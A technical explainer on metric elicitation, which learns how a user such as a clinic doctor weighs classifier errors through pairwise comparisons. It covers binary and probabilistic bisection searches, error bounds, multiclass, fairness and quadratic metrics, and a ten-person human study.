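For a linear metric, one comparison per round can be enough. Two thresholds of the same model differ only in how they treat patients whose risks fall between them. The doctor prefers the lower threshold exactly when her own threshold is below the average risk of those patients. Between A and B there are 25 patients with cancer and 70 without, so the average risk is 25/95, or 0.263, the same value that her choice between A and B gave earlier. The learner could therefore look for two thresholds where the patients between them have an average risk at the midpoint of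 the current interval. A single answer would then halve the interval.

*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) addresses the related problem of learning how much a user values a correct but vague answer, halving the range of possible values with each comparison. Its classifiers may give several possible labels when the correct one is uncertain. Suppose one classifier gives a correct single label in 80% of cases. A more cautious one does so in 65%, and in another 20% gives two labels that include the correct one. A user who values a correct pair of labels at 0.75 of a correct single label would be indifferent, because 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. A user who prefers the cautious classifier must therefore value a correct pair at more than 0.75.

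The four-comparison search is still useful because it requires only a single peak, so it works for nonlinear metrics too. The extra answers can also reveal inconsistencies.

### An error that more questions cannot remove

So far the doctor has made no mistakes. Now suppose that she makes near-tie errors, with a tolerance of ε_Ω. (A later section covers random error.) With both weight vectors scaled to length 1, Hiranandani and colleagues give this bound:

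‖m* − m̂‖∞ ≤ √2·ε + (2/k₀)·√(2k₁ε_Ω)

Here m* contains the true weights, m̂ contains the recovered weights, and ε is the search tolerance. The left side is the larger of the errors in the two weights. The constants k₀ and k₁ bound the share of patients whose risk is near the best threshold. For any small distance ν, the share whose risk is within ν above the threshold must lie between k₀ν and k₁ν, and so must the share within ν below it.

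The table uses k₀ = k₁ = 1 and ε_Ω = 0.0002. The 2019 algorithm searches over the angle of the weight vector, from 0 to π/2 radians, so ε is in radians here.

| ε | Comparisons | √2·ε | (2/k₀)·√(2k₁ε_Ω) | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| 0.001 | 44 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 56 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

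Asking more questions reduces only the part of the bound that depends on ε, leaving a floor of 0.040. This floor is proportional to the square root of ε_Ω because the score is almost flat near its peak. Moving the threshold a small distance x from the best value lowers the score by an amount proportional to x², so many thresholds score nearly the same and the doctor may confuse them. Halving the floor would require cutting ε_Ω to a quarter of its value. The floor is higher when few patients have risks near the threshold. If k₀ and k₁ were both 0.1, it would rise from 0.040 to 0.126.

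An ε_Ω of 0.0002 is very demanding, because at the clinic's weights it requires the doctor to always notice a difference of about 1.4 false alarms per 1,000 patients. In the earlier example, she could misjudge gaps of up to 50, which corresponds to an ε_Ω of about 0.007 and a floor of 0.24. That floor is larger than her entire weight on true negatives (0.141), so the bound guarantees almost nothing about her ratio.

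The clinic's table shows how such mistakes could happen. All the gaps in round 1 are above 50, so her answers are reliable. In round 2, the costs at 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 differ by only 23, 43 and 39 from one threshold to the next. If she gets all three comparisons wrong, the learner will keep the interval from 0.25 to 0.5, which excludes her true threshold. If she keeps making mistakes in the same direction, the search will end near 0.5, at a cost 105 above the best.

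This example also exposes a weakness in the proof, which assumes that the search ends at a score within ε_Ω of the best. Several small mistakes in the same direction can add up to more than ε_Ω, so I would use the formula as a guide to how the floor behaves and not rely on its exact constants.

### Ratio metrics such as F1

The best-known ratio of two weighted sums is F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

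For the seven thresholds in the clinic's table, F1 is 0.18, 0.62, 0.67, 0.68, 0.67, 0.50 and 0. F1 also has a single peak, so the same search would find the threshold preferred by a doctor who judges classifiers by F1. That threshold is about 0.34.

However, a doctor with a linear metric who considers a missed cancer about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm has the same favourite threshold. The two doctors still disagree about other classifiers. If they had to choose between flagging everyone and flagging nobody, the first would flag everyone (an F1 of 0.18 against 0). The second would flag nobody, because she considers 100 missed cancers as bad as about 190 false alarms, and flagging everyone would cause 900. Finding the peak is therefore not enough to identify a ratio metric.

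Hiranandani and colleagues add a search for the doctor's least favourite classifier. It lies on the lower boundary of the achievable set, where classifiers flag the patients whose risk is below a threshold. The learner runs the same algorithm there with her answers reversed. They write the unknown metric as

φ = (p₁₁·TP + p₀₀·TN) / (q₁₁·TP + q₀₀·TN + q₀)

and scale it so that p₁₁ and p₀₀ add up to 1. Each search finds a point on the boundary and the slope of the boundary there. For any assumed value of p₁₁, the result of either search is enough to calculate all the other weights.

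The learner then finds p₁₁ by a grid search. It tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculates two candidate metrics for each, one from the best classifier and one from the worst. When p₁₁ is right, one candidate is a constant multiple of the other. The learner therefore scores many error tables with both candidates and picks the value of p₁₁ for which the ratio between their scores varies least. This step needs no more answers, so reaching a tolerance of 0.05 radians takes 40 comparisons in total. If the learner already knows that the metric is F1 or another F-measure, p₁₁ is 1 and the search for the best classifier is enough.

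In half of those 40 comparisons, the doctor has to choose between classifiers that flag the healthiest patients and ignore the sickest. No clinic would consider buying such classifiers, and she may not have stable preferences about them.

### Tests with simulated annotators

In their 2019 experiments, Hiranandani and colleagues had a program answer every question according to a known metric, then checked whether the algorithm recovered that metric. They reported results for eight linear metrics on synthetic data with known risks, using a tolerance of 0.02 radians. Every recovered weight was within 0.01 of the true one.

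They then used two real datasets, with 569 breast cancer cases and 19,020 cases from the MAGIC telescope. They estimated the risks by logistic regression with two settings of the regularisation parameter λ, and tested 28 linear metrics. The table gives the share of metrics that the algorithm failed to recover within the tolerance.

| Tolerance (radians) | MAGIC, λ = 10 | MAGIC, λ = 1 | Breast cancer, λ = 10 | Breast cancer, λ = 1 |
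|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 57% | 54% | 79% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 36% | 43% | 64% |
| 0.08 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 57% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 7% | 7% | 43% |

The simulated annotator never made a mistake, so these failures come from the data. With few cases, many neighbouring thresholds produce the same error table, and the search gets stuck at the closest table it can reach. The tables are also only estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that Hiranandani and colleagues cite, 569 cases are enough to estimate TP to within about 0.057 with 95% probability, and 19,020 cases to within about 0.010.

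The most lenient tolerance is too loose when one type of error matters much more than the other. If a doctor's true ratio is 7 and the recovered angle is off by 0.11 radians, the recovered ratio could be anywhere between 3.9 and 31. An angle off by at most 0.02 radians would keep it between 6.1 and 8.2.

The results for ratio metrics on MAGIC were mixed. These are the four metrics for which the learner had to run the grid search:

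| True p₁₁ and p₀₀ | Recovered p₁₁ and p₀₀ | Recovered score divided by true score, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.40, 0.60 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.20, 0.80 | 0.19, 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.004 |

In the top row, the true weight on true positives in the numerator was 0.80, but the recovered weight was 0.23. The recovered scores still stayed close to 0.84 times the true ones, because errors in the numerator and denominator largely cancelled out, and a constant factor does not affect which classifier is better. On the synthetic data, the recovered numerator weights were within 0.08 of the true ones.

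A clinic could therefore use such a metric to choose a threshold, but it should not interpret the weights as the doctor's priorities. Even the threshold was sometimes wrong, because for two of the six ratio metrics tested on MAGIC, the recovered metric peaked at a different classifier from the true one. Hiranandani and colleagues also calculated the ratios in the table only for classifiers on the upper boundary, so the scores may be less proportional for other classifiers.

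Later extensions have also relied on simulation. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) added considerations such as price and latency to a multiclass version of the method and tested it on synthetic data.

### Ten people and a cancer task

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ran the algorithm with real people, which they believed no one had done before. The ten participants were aged 25 to 28, and all were graduate students or had a master's degree or doctorate. Five knew nothing about machine learning. Five knew nothing about healthcare, two had some knowledge of it, and three did not say.

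Participants chose which of two computer systems a doctor should use to diagnose cancer. Ali and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on half of a breast cancer dataset with 699 cases, and calculated error tables for different thresholds on the other half. They showed each table as a flow chart and a bar chart, with numbers out of 100 patients. After some practice questions, each participant went through the binary search, with thresholds from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.05. Each participant then compared fifteen random pairs of tables, without knowing that the search was over. Ali and colleagues counted how often the recovered metric agreed with these fifteen choices.

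| Weight on TN | Weight on TP | Implied ratio | Participants | Agreement on the fifteen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.969 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 0.859 | 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 0.672 | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 0.641 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

Overall, the metrics agreed with 136 of the 150 choices, or 91%. The ratios are imprecise because the search still leaves an interval of about 0.03 around each threshold after five rounds. A ratio of 31 could be anything from 20 to 63, and the difference between 6.1 and 7 may not be real.

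In interviews afterwards, everyone said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. They found comparing two tables easier than giving a number. Ali and colleagues see this as further evidence that the method is effective. It supports asking for comparisons, but people who struggle to state a ratio could also compare tables inconsistently.

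The participants also seemed to take longer over similar tables, although nobody timed them. Hiranandani's thesis, which describes the same study, takes this as support for the near-tie error model. One participant complained that the numbers were sometimes "really close". Rounding to whole patients out of 100 made this worse, since two different tables could look almost identical. The thesis therefore recommends larger totals, such as 10,000. Some participants wanted to know the stage of the cancer, or the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm, which suggests that the tables left out things that mattered to them.

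### Would a cruder rule have done as well?

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline, so it is unclear how good 91% is. Fifteen questions per person also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement is 60% to 98% for a participant with 13 matches out of 15, and 45% to 92% for the participant with 11.

The choice of test pairs made high agreement likely. According to the thesis, the tables came from a circle around the centre of the achievable set. If they were spread evenly in all directions, one table would be better on both TP and TN in about half of the pairs, and any sensible metric would score that table higher. If the participants always chose that table too, all 14 disagreements fell among the remaining 75 or so pairs, where agreement was only about 81%.

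We can estimate how well simpler rules would have done. If pairs are spread evenly in all directions, the share on which two linear metrics disagree is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. The rule "always choose the system that misses fewer cancers" puts all the weight on TP. Its weight vector is 8.1 degrees from that of a metric with a ratio of 7, so the two would disagree on only 4.5% of pairs.

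This rule would agree with the ten recovered metrics on about 94% of pairs on average, and plain accuracy would agree on about 81%. These figures compare the rules with the recovered metrics, not with the participants' actual choices, so they do not prove that the crude rule would have beaten 91%. But they show that the test could hardly distinguish a carefully elicited ratio from a general preference for catching cancers. Most participants said they had preferred the system with fewer missed cancers, although some also considered the number of false alarms.

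A better test would use pairs on which the recovered metric and the crude rule disagree. For example, one system might miss two fewer cancers than another but raise 30 more false alarms. For a participant with a ratio of 7, the crude rule favours the first system, but the recovered metric favours the second. As another baseline, Ali and colleagues suggest asking participants to guess their ratio before the search. If the guesses predicted later choices as well as the recovered metric did, the search would have added little.

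*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of predictive models to find out which existing definition of fairness best matched their judgements. The models in each pair had similar accuracy, so the answers do not show how people trade accuracy against fairness.

Lopes de Souza and colleagues tried to make each comparison easier. They consider abstract tables of numbers hard for non-experts, so their procedure shows the user a few actual cases with both classifiers' predictions. On six datasets, each comparison needed between 4 and 12 cases. They simulated the user, and they name experiments with real users as the most obvious next step.

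## Metrics with more classes, groups or curved penalties

So far, one decision threshold has determined the doctor's whole metric, but one threshold is not enough when there are several kinds of error. Suppose the clinic wants a classifier with three labels, and the doctor assigns the following penalties.

| True condition | Labelled healthy | Labelled slow-growing | Labelled aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
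| Healthy | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Slow-growing cancer | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Aggressive cancer | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Two patients each have a 20% chance of cancer. The first has a 19% chance of a slow-growing cancer and a 1% chance of an aggressive one. The expected costs of the labels "healthy", "slow-growing" and "aggressive" are 0.87, 1.00 and 2.78, so "healthy" is best. For the second patient, the chances are 5% and 15% and the costs are 4.65, 3.80 and 2.50, so "aggressive" is best. A threshold on the overall risk of cancer would treat both patients the same, so it can't choose the best label for each.

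With k classes, the error table has k² cells. Each row's total depends only on how common that class is, which leaves q = k² − k kinds of error to weigh. That is 6 for three classes and 90 for ten. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so the learner has to find one fewer number, 5 or 89.

### Weights on correct labels only

In *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues offer a simpler option, the diagonal metric, for people who don't need all these weights. It has one weight per class and uses only the table's diagonal cells, which count correct labels. It cannot express the doctor's view that calling an aggressive cancer healthy (30) is worse than calling it slow-growing (20), because it counts both as aggressive cancers that the classifier failed to identify.

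To learn a diagonal metric, the learner asks about classifiers that use only two of the labels, such as "healthy" and "aggressive". The best such classifier again follows a threshold rule, so the binary search from the previous section finds the ratio of the two weights. The learner then repeats the search with "healthy" and "slow-growing", and combines the ratios. The number of questions is

4(k − 1)·⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉

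where the brackets mean rounding up. At ε = 0.01, three classes take 56 questions and ten take 252. If the doctor's true ratio for aggressive cancers is 25, her answers will put it between about 23 and 28.

In a simulation with known probabilities, the method estimated weights of 0.21, 0.59 and 0.20 as 0.21, 0.60 and 0.20. On a real dataset with 78,823 cases and three classes, it recovered all 100 randomly chosen metrics to within 0.12 per weight. It could fail at tolerances of 0.04 to 0.08, for the same reason as in the two-class case.

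### One search for each error weight

A full linear metric has a separate weight for every kind of error. The learner can no longer search along the edge of the achievable set, because with three or more classes this edge can have flat parts, where many tables tie for best.

Hiranandani and colleagues restrict the questions to a sphere inside the achievable set, centred on the table of a classifier that picks labels at random. Each set of weights has exactly one best point on the sphere, which lies in the direction of the weights from the centre. Finding the doctor's favourite table on the sphere therefore reveals her weights.

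A direction in q dimensions can be described by q − 1 angles. The learner holds all but one of them fixed, finds the best value of that one by binary search, and moves on to the next. The best value of each angle depends on the others, so the learner has to go through them more than once. Two cycles were enough in the experiments, which gives

4·2(q − 1)·⌈log₂(π/(2ε))⌉

questions, or 320 for three classes and 5,696 for ten. The paper describes the cost as linear, but this means linear in the number of weights, so it grows with the square of the number of classes. Ratio metrics take twice as many questions.

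The sphere is often very small, which is a serious problem for human annotators. The random classifier labels 1/k of each class correctly, and the number of correct labels cannot be negative. If the rarest class makes up a share ζ of all cases, the radius therefore cannot exceed ζ/(k√(k − 1)), however predictable the classes are. This limit is 0.079 for three equally common classes and 0.0033 for ten. With ten classes, the number of errors of any one kind can differ from the random classifier's by at most about 3 cases in 1,000, and the number of correct labels for any one class by at most 10 in 1,000.

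Near-tie errors matter more on a small sphere. For tolerance ε_Ω and radius ρ, the bound on the typical error per weight is proportional to ε + √(ε_Ω/ρ). With the demanding tolerance of 0.0002 from the previous section, the second term is at least 0.05 for three classes and 0.25 for ten, ignoring constant factors. A typical weight in a vector of length 1 is about 0.41 with three classes and 0.11 with ten, so the guarantee is of little use for ten classes unless the annotator is almost perfect.

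### Penalties for gaps between groups

A clinic may also care whether its classifier works equally well for insured and uninsured patients. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, write such a metric as a cost, so lower is better:

cost = (1 − λ)·(weighted error rates) + λ·(weighted gaps between groups)

Each gap is the absolute difference between two groups' error rates. The learner has to find the weights on errors, the penalties for gaps, and the balance λ between errors and gaps.

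For example, suppose that the two groups are equally common and that the doctor weights missed cancers at 0.8 and false alarms at 0.6. She penalises only gaps in missed cancers, with a weight of 1. Classifier X misses 20% of cancers among uninsured patients and 10% among insured ones. Classifier Y misses 17% in both groups, and the false-alarm rates are all the same. X misses fewer cancers overall (15%), but has a 10-point gap between the groups. The doctor will prefer Y if λ is above 0.14.

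The absolute values create kinks in the metric, so the learner chooses questions that avoid them.

1. **Weights on errors.** Each classifier in the comparison has the same error rates for every group. All gaps are zero, so the answers depend only on the error weights, and one sphere search finds them.
2. **Penalties for gaps.** One group gets a classifier that gives everyone the same label, while the other group's classifier varies. If every uninsured patient is labelled healthy, that group's rate of missed cancers is 100% and its false-alarm rate is 0%. The learner then knows in advance which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values disappear. The answers reflect both the error weights and the gap penalties, and two searches with different fixed labels are enough to separate them.
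3. **The balance.** All groups but one get the random classifier. For each candidate λ, the learner calculates which table for the remaining group to show, and the annotator compares the tables for different candidates. The score has a single peak at the true λ, so one binary search finds it.

With more than two groups, the second step takes two searches for every pair of groups. Hiranandani and colleagues use four cycles per search instead of two. At ε = 0.01, their formula gives 1,948 questions for three classes and two groups, and 13,468 for three classes and five groups. If the penalties are the same for every pair, five groups also take only 1,948 questions. A clinic that has already settled the first two parts can find λ with 28 questions.

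In the experiments, simulated annotators ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. The learned metrics reproduced these rankings almost perfectly and did better than metrics with one or more parts set to a default. But the separate test of how accurately the method recovers the weights assumed a sphere of radius 0.2. For error rates within each class, the largest possible radius is 0.14 with four classes and 0.10 with five, so the sphere does not fit in either case.

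The method also requires groups that don't overlap and are known in advance. It cannot detect unfairness between individuals that leaves the group rates unchanged.

### Curved penalties

A linear metric gives every percentage point the same value. Suppose one classifier correctly labels 90%, 90% and 30% of three classes, and another labels 70% of each. With equal class weights, a linear metric scores them the same. Someone who especially wants to avoid neglecting a class might prefer the Q-mean, which is 1 minus the average squared error rate. The first classifier's Q-mean is 0.83 and the second's is 0.91.

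The Q-mean is a quadratic metric. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, define these metrics as

φ(r) = Σ aᵢrᵢ + ½ Σ Bᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ

where rᵢ is the share of class i that the classifier labels correctly. There are k linear weights and k(k + 1)/2 different entries in B, which makes (k² + 3k)/2 unknowns, or 9 for three classes and 65 for ten.

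A smooth metric is nearly linear over a small range of rates, so the learner can find its local weights with a sphere search that compares only classifiers with very similar rates. For the Q-mean with three classes, these weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 at the random classifier. If the first class's rate is 10 points higher, the ratio is 0.85 : 1 : 1, because further improvement in that class is worth less. The learner uses such changes in the local weights to find B.

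The learner runs one search around the random classifier and, for each of the k classes, one around a point shifted towards that class. Each search gives only the ratios of the local weights, so the learner runs one more, on the opposite side of the centre, to put all the weights on the same scale. At ε = 0.01, the k + 2 searches take at most (k + 2)·9k·8 questions, which is 1,080 for three classes and 8,640 for ten. In simulations with three classes, the learner asked 669 questions on average, fewer than the maximum because some rounds needed fewer than three comparisons.

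The number of questions grows roughly with k², and no method based on pairwise comparisons can do much better. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that reaching an error of k√k·ε takes at least

Ω(k² log(1/(k√k·ε)))

questions, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The proof counts how many metrics are far enough apart that the learner must distinguish them. As in the two-class case, the number of answers must be at least the base-2 logarithm of that count. If we ignore the constant, this gives about 34 questions for three classes and 106 for ten at ε = 0.01. The method's maximum is many times higher, so it is close to optimal in how its cost grows, but there may still be room to reduce the number of questions.

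Near-tie errors are also more harmful here. The linear approximation is accurate only on a small sphere, but options on a small sphere are harder to tell apart. With radius s, the error bound includes the term √(s + ε_Ω/s), which is smallest when s = √ε_Ω. Even at that radius, halving the term requires a tolerance ε_Ω that is 16 times smaller, compared with 4 times smaller for the linear method.

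Extra structure in the metric can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If B is diagonal, meaning that the value of improving one class does not depend on the others, the number of questions grows with k instead of k². Classes whose errors are similarly serious can also share weights. Merging ten classes into three clusters reduces the maximum number of questions from 8,640 to 1,080.

Hiranandani and colleagues simulated an annotator whose metric was quadratic in all the error rates. On two datasets, a quadratic metric based only on the rates of correct labels ranked classifiers very similarly to the annotator, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 1.00. A linear metric with weights for all errors reached only 0.77 and 0.62. Both datasets have only two classes, so the rates of correct labels already determine all the error rates. The results therefore support allowing for curvature,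 but not leaving out the other error rates when there are many classes.

### Can people answer these questions?

The table gives the number of questions at ε = 0.01 and the time they would take at a hypothetical 30 seconds each. The methods use different numbers of cycles, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Metric | Unknowns, k = 3 | Questions, k = 3 | Unknowns, k = 10 | Questions, k = 10 | Time, k = 10 |
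|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear | 3 | 56 | 10 | 252 | 2 hours |
| Full linear | 6 | 320 | 90 | 5,696 | 47 hours |
| Linear with two groups | 13 | 1,948 | 181 | 34,204 | 285 hours |
| Quadratic in correct labels | 9 | up to 1,080 | 65 | up to 8,640 | 72 hours |

The questions are hard to answer as well as numerous. A table for ten classes has 100 cells, and changing a single angle can change all 90 kinds of error at once. The group questions are also strange. To learn the penalties for gaps, the clinic would have to ask the doctor to choose between two systems that both miss every cancer among uninsured patients, and she might reasonably refuse.

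None of these papers tests its method for more classes, groups or curved penalties on people. The closest evidence is the ten-person study by Ali and colleagues, which used only two classes. Participants were uncomfortable with some of the practice questions, and after a few rounds they tended to look only at the flow charts and ignore the bar charts. They also wanted to see the share of cancers found as well as the raw counts. Since they needed this much help with four cells, it would be risky to assume that people could compare a hundred.

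Hiranandani and colleagues suggest using A/B tests, with users' engagement as the answer, so nobody has to read a table. Large internet companies already run thousands of such tests a day. But all the sphere methods compare classifiers near the random one, so a company would have to give its users a very poor service to learn what they value, and a clinic could not do this at all. Choosing questions by how much they are expected to reveal, which a later section covers, may reduce the number of questions but does not make large tables easier to read.

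The diagonal method is much more realistic for people. Its classifiers use only two labels, so two numbers describe each option, much like the tables in the two-class study. However, the doctor has to ignore that these classifiers never identify the remaining classes. For our clinic, I would start with those 56 questions, then add a few comparisons between classifiers that miss the same number of aggressive cancers but label the missed cases differently. If she consistently prefers "slow-growing" to "healthy" for these patients, the clinic needs a separate weight for that distinction.

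## Asking when any answer may be wrong

Binary search permanently discards part of the range after each round. This is reasonably safe if the doctor errs only on near ties, but under random error she can also get an easy question wrong. Suppose the clinic asks her about one patient at a time and halves the range after each answer. Seven answers narrow her threshold to an interval of width 0.008. But if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are correct is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

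Early mistakes distort the estimate most. The doctor's true threshold is 0.125, so she should order a biopsy for a patient with a 50% risk. If she says no by mistake, the learner keeps the interval from 0.5 to 1. She will then correctly say yes for every later patient, and the search will end just above 0.5, which implies a ratio of about 1 instead of 7. A mistake on the seventh question would move the estimate by less than 0.01.

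The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer.

| Answers per question | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that all seven majorities are right | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% | 7 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 82% | 21 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 94% | 35 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 98% | 49 |

These figures assume that her mistakes are independent. If the clinic shows her the same patient five times, she may remember her first answer and repeat it, so the clinic should instead show her different patients with similar risks.

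### Probabilistic bisection

Probabilistic bisection, which goes back to work by Horstein in 1963, never rules out a threshold completely. The learner keeps a belief, which is a probability density over all possible thresholds. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, describe three steps that the learner repeats:

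1. Find the median of the belief, so that the threshold is equally likely to be on either side.
2. Ask about a patient whose risk equals the median.
3. Multiply the density by 2p on the side that the answer favours and by 2(1 − p) on the other side, where p is the assumed reliability (the chance that an answer is correct).

The doctor says yes when a patient's risk is at or above her threshold, so a yes at a risk of 0.5 is evidence that her threshold is at or below 0.5. The update should therefore add weight to the lower side after a yes and to the upper side after a no.

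Suppose the learner starts with a uniform belief and assumes a reliability of 0.8. After the doctor says yes to a patient with a risk of 0.5, the density is 1.6 below 0.5 and 0.4 above it. The new median is 0.5/1.6 = 0.3125. If the doctor then says no to a patient with that risk, the density becomes 0.64 below 0.3125, 2.56 between 0.3125 and 0.5, and 0.64 above 0.5. The lowest interval holds 0.2 of the probability, so the median is 0.3125 + 0.3/2.56, or about 0.43.

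That "no" was a mistake, because 0.3125 is well above her threshold of 0.125. The table shows what happens if she answers the next four questions correctly.

| Patient's risk | Answer | Correct? | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | Yes | Yes | 0.313 |
| 0.313 | No | No | 0.430 |
| 0.430 | Yes | Yes | 0.356 |
| 0.356 | Yes | Yes | 0.305 |
| 0.305 | Yes | Yes | 0.191 |
| 0.191 | Yes | Yes | 0.119 |

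Two correct answers bring the median back below the point of the mistake, and two more bring it close to 0.125. An ordinary binary search would have asked its second question at 0.25 and, after a mistaken no, could never have returned an estimate below 0.25.

Anyone implementing the method should check the direction of the update, because the two branches appear to be swapped in the pseudocode that Robertson and colleagues printed in 2023. As printed, a yes raises the density above the patient's risk, but their explanation of the threshold rule implies the opposite. A yes at 0.5 would then move the median to 0.6875, and the doctor's next answers would push it towards 1. A trial run with a simulated doctor whose threshold is known would expose the problem.

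The learner can also use the belief when the questions compare error tables. It picks two thresholds by the average risk of the patients between them, as in the one-comparison version of binary search, but that average should now equal the median of the belief. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, in *Probabilistic Performance Metric Elicitation*, took this approach to comparisons between classifiers and allowed for general noise models, including ones in which the reliability of an answer depends on where the question falls.

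The starting belief should give every possible threshold a positive density, because no evidence can raise a density of zero. Her first two choices among classifiers A, B and C seemed to put her threshold between 0.059 and 0.263. If each answer was 90% reliable and the starting belief was uniform, the probability that her threshold lies in that range is about 70%.

### Compared with repeating each question

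Majority voting needs fewer answers if the learner stops as soon as the outcome is certain, for example after three matching answers out of a possible five. The table compares this version with probabilistic bisection for finding which of 128 equal intervals contains the threshold. The bisection figures come from a bound by Burnashev and Zigangirov, quoted in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023).

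| Reliability | Method | Chance of success | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Best of 5 | 94% | 23 |
| 0.9 | Best of 7 | 98% | 31 |
| 0.9 | Probabilistic bisection | At least 95% | At most 27 |
| 0.8 | Best of 13 | 95% | 61 |
| 0.8 | Probabilistic bisection | At least 95% | At most 48 |

At a reliability of 0.9, voting is about as good as the guarantee for bisection, but at 0.8, bisection needs at least a fifth fewer answers than voting. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that any method needs, on average, roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the information in each answer. For 128 intervals, this is about 13 answers at a reliability of 0.9 and 25 at 0.8.

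Gretta and Price's experiments also suggest that the gain is small for problems of the clinic's size. Their algorithm, which builds on a belief of this kind, beat repetition once there were at least 1,000 candidates. With a billion candidates, repetition needed 2.3 times as many answers. Two older algorithms by Karp and Kleinberg did worse than repetition, although in theory the number of answers they need grows more slowly. A clinic choosing among 100 thresholds could reasonably just repeat its questions. The stronger reasons to keep a belief are that it can include earlier evidence and shows how uncertain the estimate still is.

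### Preference learning as a game

Robertson and colleagues describe the search as a game between a person and a machine, which they call cooperative inverse decision theory. Both players receive the same score:

−|τ_R − τ*|

Here τ* is the person's preferred threshold and τ_R is the machine's estimate, so the person and the machine both do best when the estimate is exact. Only the person knows τ*. In each round, the machine chooses a patient with any level of risk, and the person says yes or no. The person may give whichever answer best helps the machine, even if they would decide differently in the clinic.

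Robertson and colleagues prove that if every threshold is equally likely at the start, ordinary binary search is the joint policy with the best expected score for any number of rounds. The person answers truthfully according to τ*, and the machine asks about the median and treats every answer as correct.

To see why the midpoint is best, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The median is the best guess, with an average error of 1/4. A question at t leaves an interval of length t with probability t, and one of length 1 − t otherwise. The average error after the answer is therefore

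(t² + (1 − t)²)/4

which is lowest at t = 1/2, where it equals 1/8. Each later answer halves the error again, so convergence is geometric. A learner who only observes past decisions does much worse, because its error shrinks at best in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of decisions.

| Acceptable error in the threshold | Observed decisions (δ = 0.05, p_c = 1) | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
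| 0.02 | 185 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 369 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 738 | 7 |

The whole improvement comes from choosing the patients, since the doctor answers the same way in both cases. The clinic therefore needs enough patients at every risk level the machine might choose. The proof also assumes the doctor's answers are never wrong. If they are correct with a constant probability above one half, probabilistic bisection still converges geometrically, but more slowly.

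The doctor may have a reason to answer strategically if her usual decisions don't match her considered view. Suppose in practice she orders a biopsy half the time at a risk of 10%, but thinks the right threshold is 12.5%. To steer the machine to 12.5%, she would have to say no to a biopsy more often than she normally does for patients whose risk is between the two values. Robertson and colleagues want this range to be small, so that people don't have to think about how the machine will interpret their answers.

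### When reliability falls near the threshold

It is unrealistic to assume that the doctor is equally reliable on every question. She will almost always recognise that a patient with a 60% risk needs a biopsy, but she may be close to guessing when the risk is 13%. The questions get harder as the search approaches her threshold.

Frazier and colleagues deal with this by repeating each question until the answer is clear. Let S be the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers after m patients with similar risks. The learner stops when

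|S| ≥ √(2m·(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

and takes the majority answer. The chance that this answer points in the wrong direction is at most γ/2, whatever the doctor's reliability, provided that she is right more often than not. With γ = 0.1, the result is at least 95% reliable. The learner then updates its belief once, using an assumed reliability slightly below 95%.

The next table gives the approximate number of answers needed at a single risk level when γ = 0.1. Each number is based on when the average lead reaches the stopping boundary, so individual tests may stop earlier or later.

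| Reliability of one answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 17 |
| 0.80 | 33 |
| 0.60 | 417 |
| 0.55 | 1,980 |

The error still shrinks geometrically with the number of risk levels tested. But each test needs more answers the closer its risk level is to the threshold, without limit, so the error shrinks much more slowly per answer. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error after T answers shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, a rate at which halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The exponential advantage in the game therefore depends on answers remaining clearly better than guesses right up to the threshold.

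Robertson and colleagues use the same stopping rule in their practical algorithm. Their final estimate is a weighted average of all the risk levels tested. Levels that took more answers get more weight, because a long test suggests that the level is close to the threshold. They say they did not fully analyse how strong this weighting should be. The same voting procedure can handle a group of experts by treating them as one person whose threshold varies.

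### Tests with simulated experts

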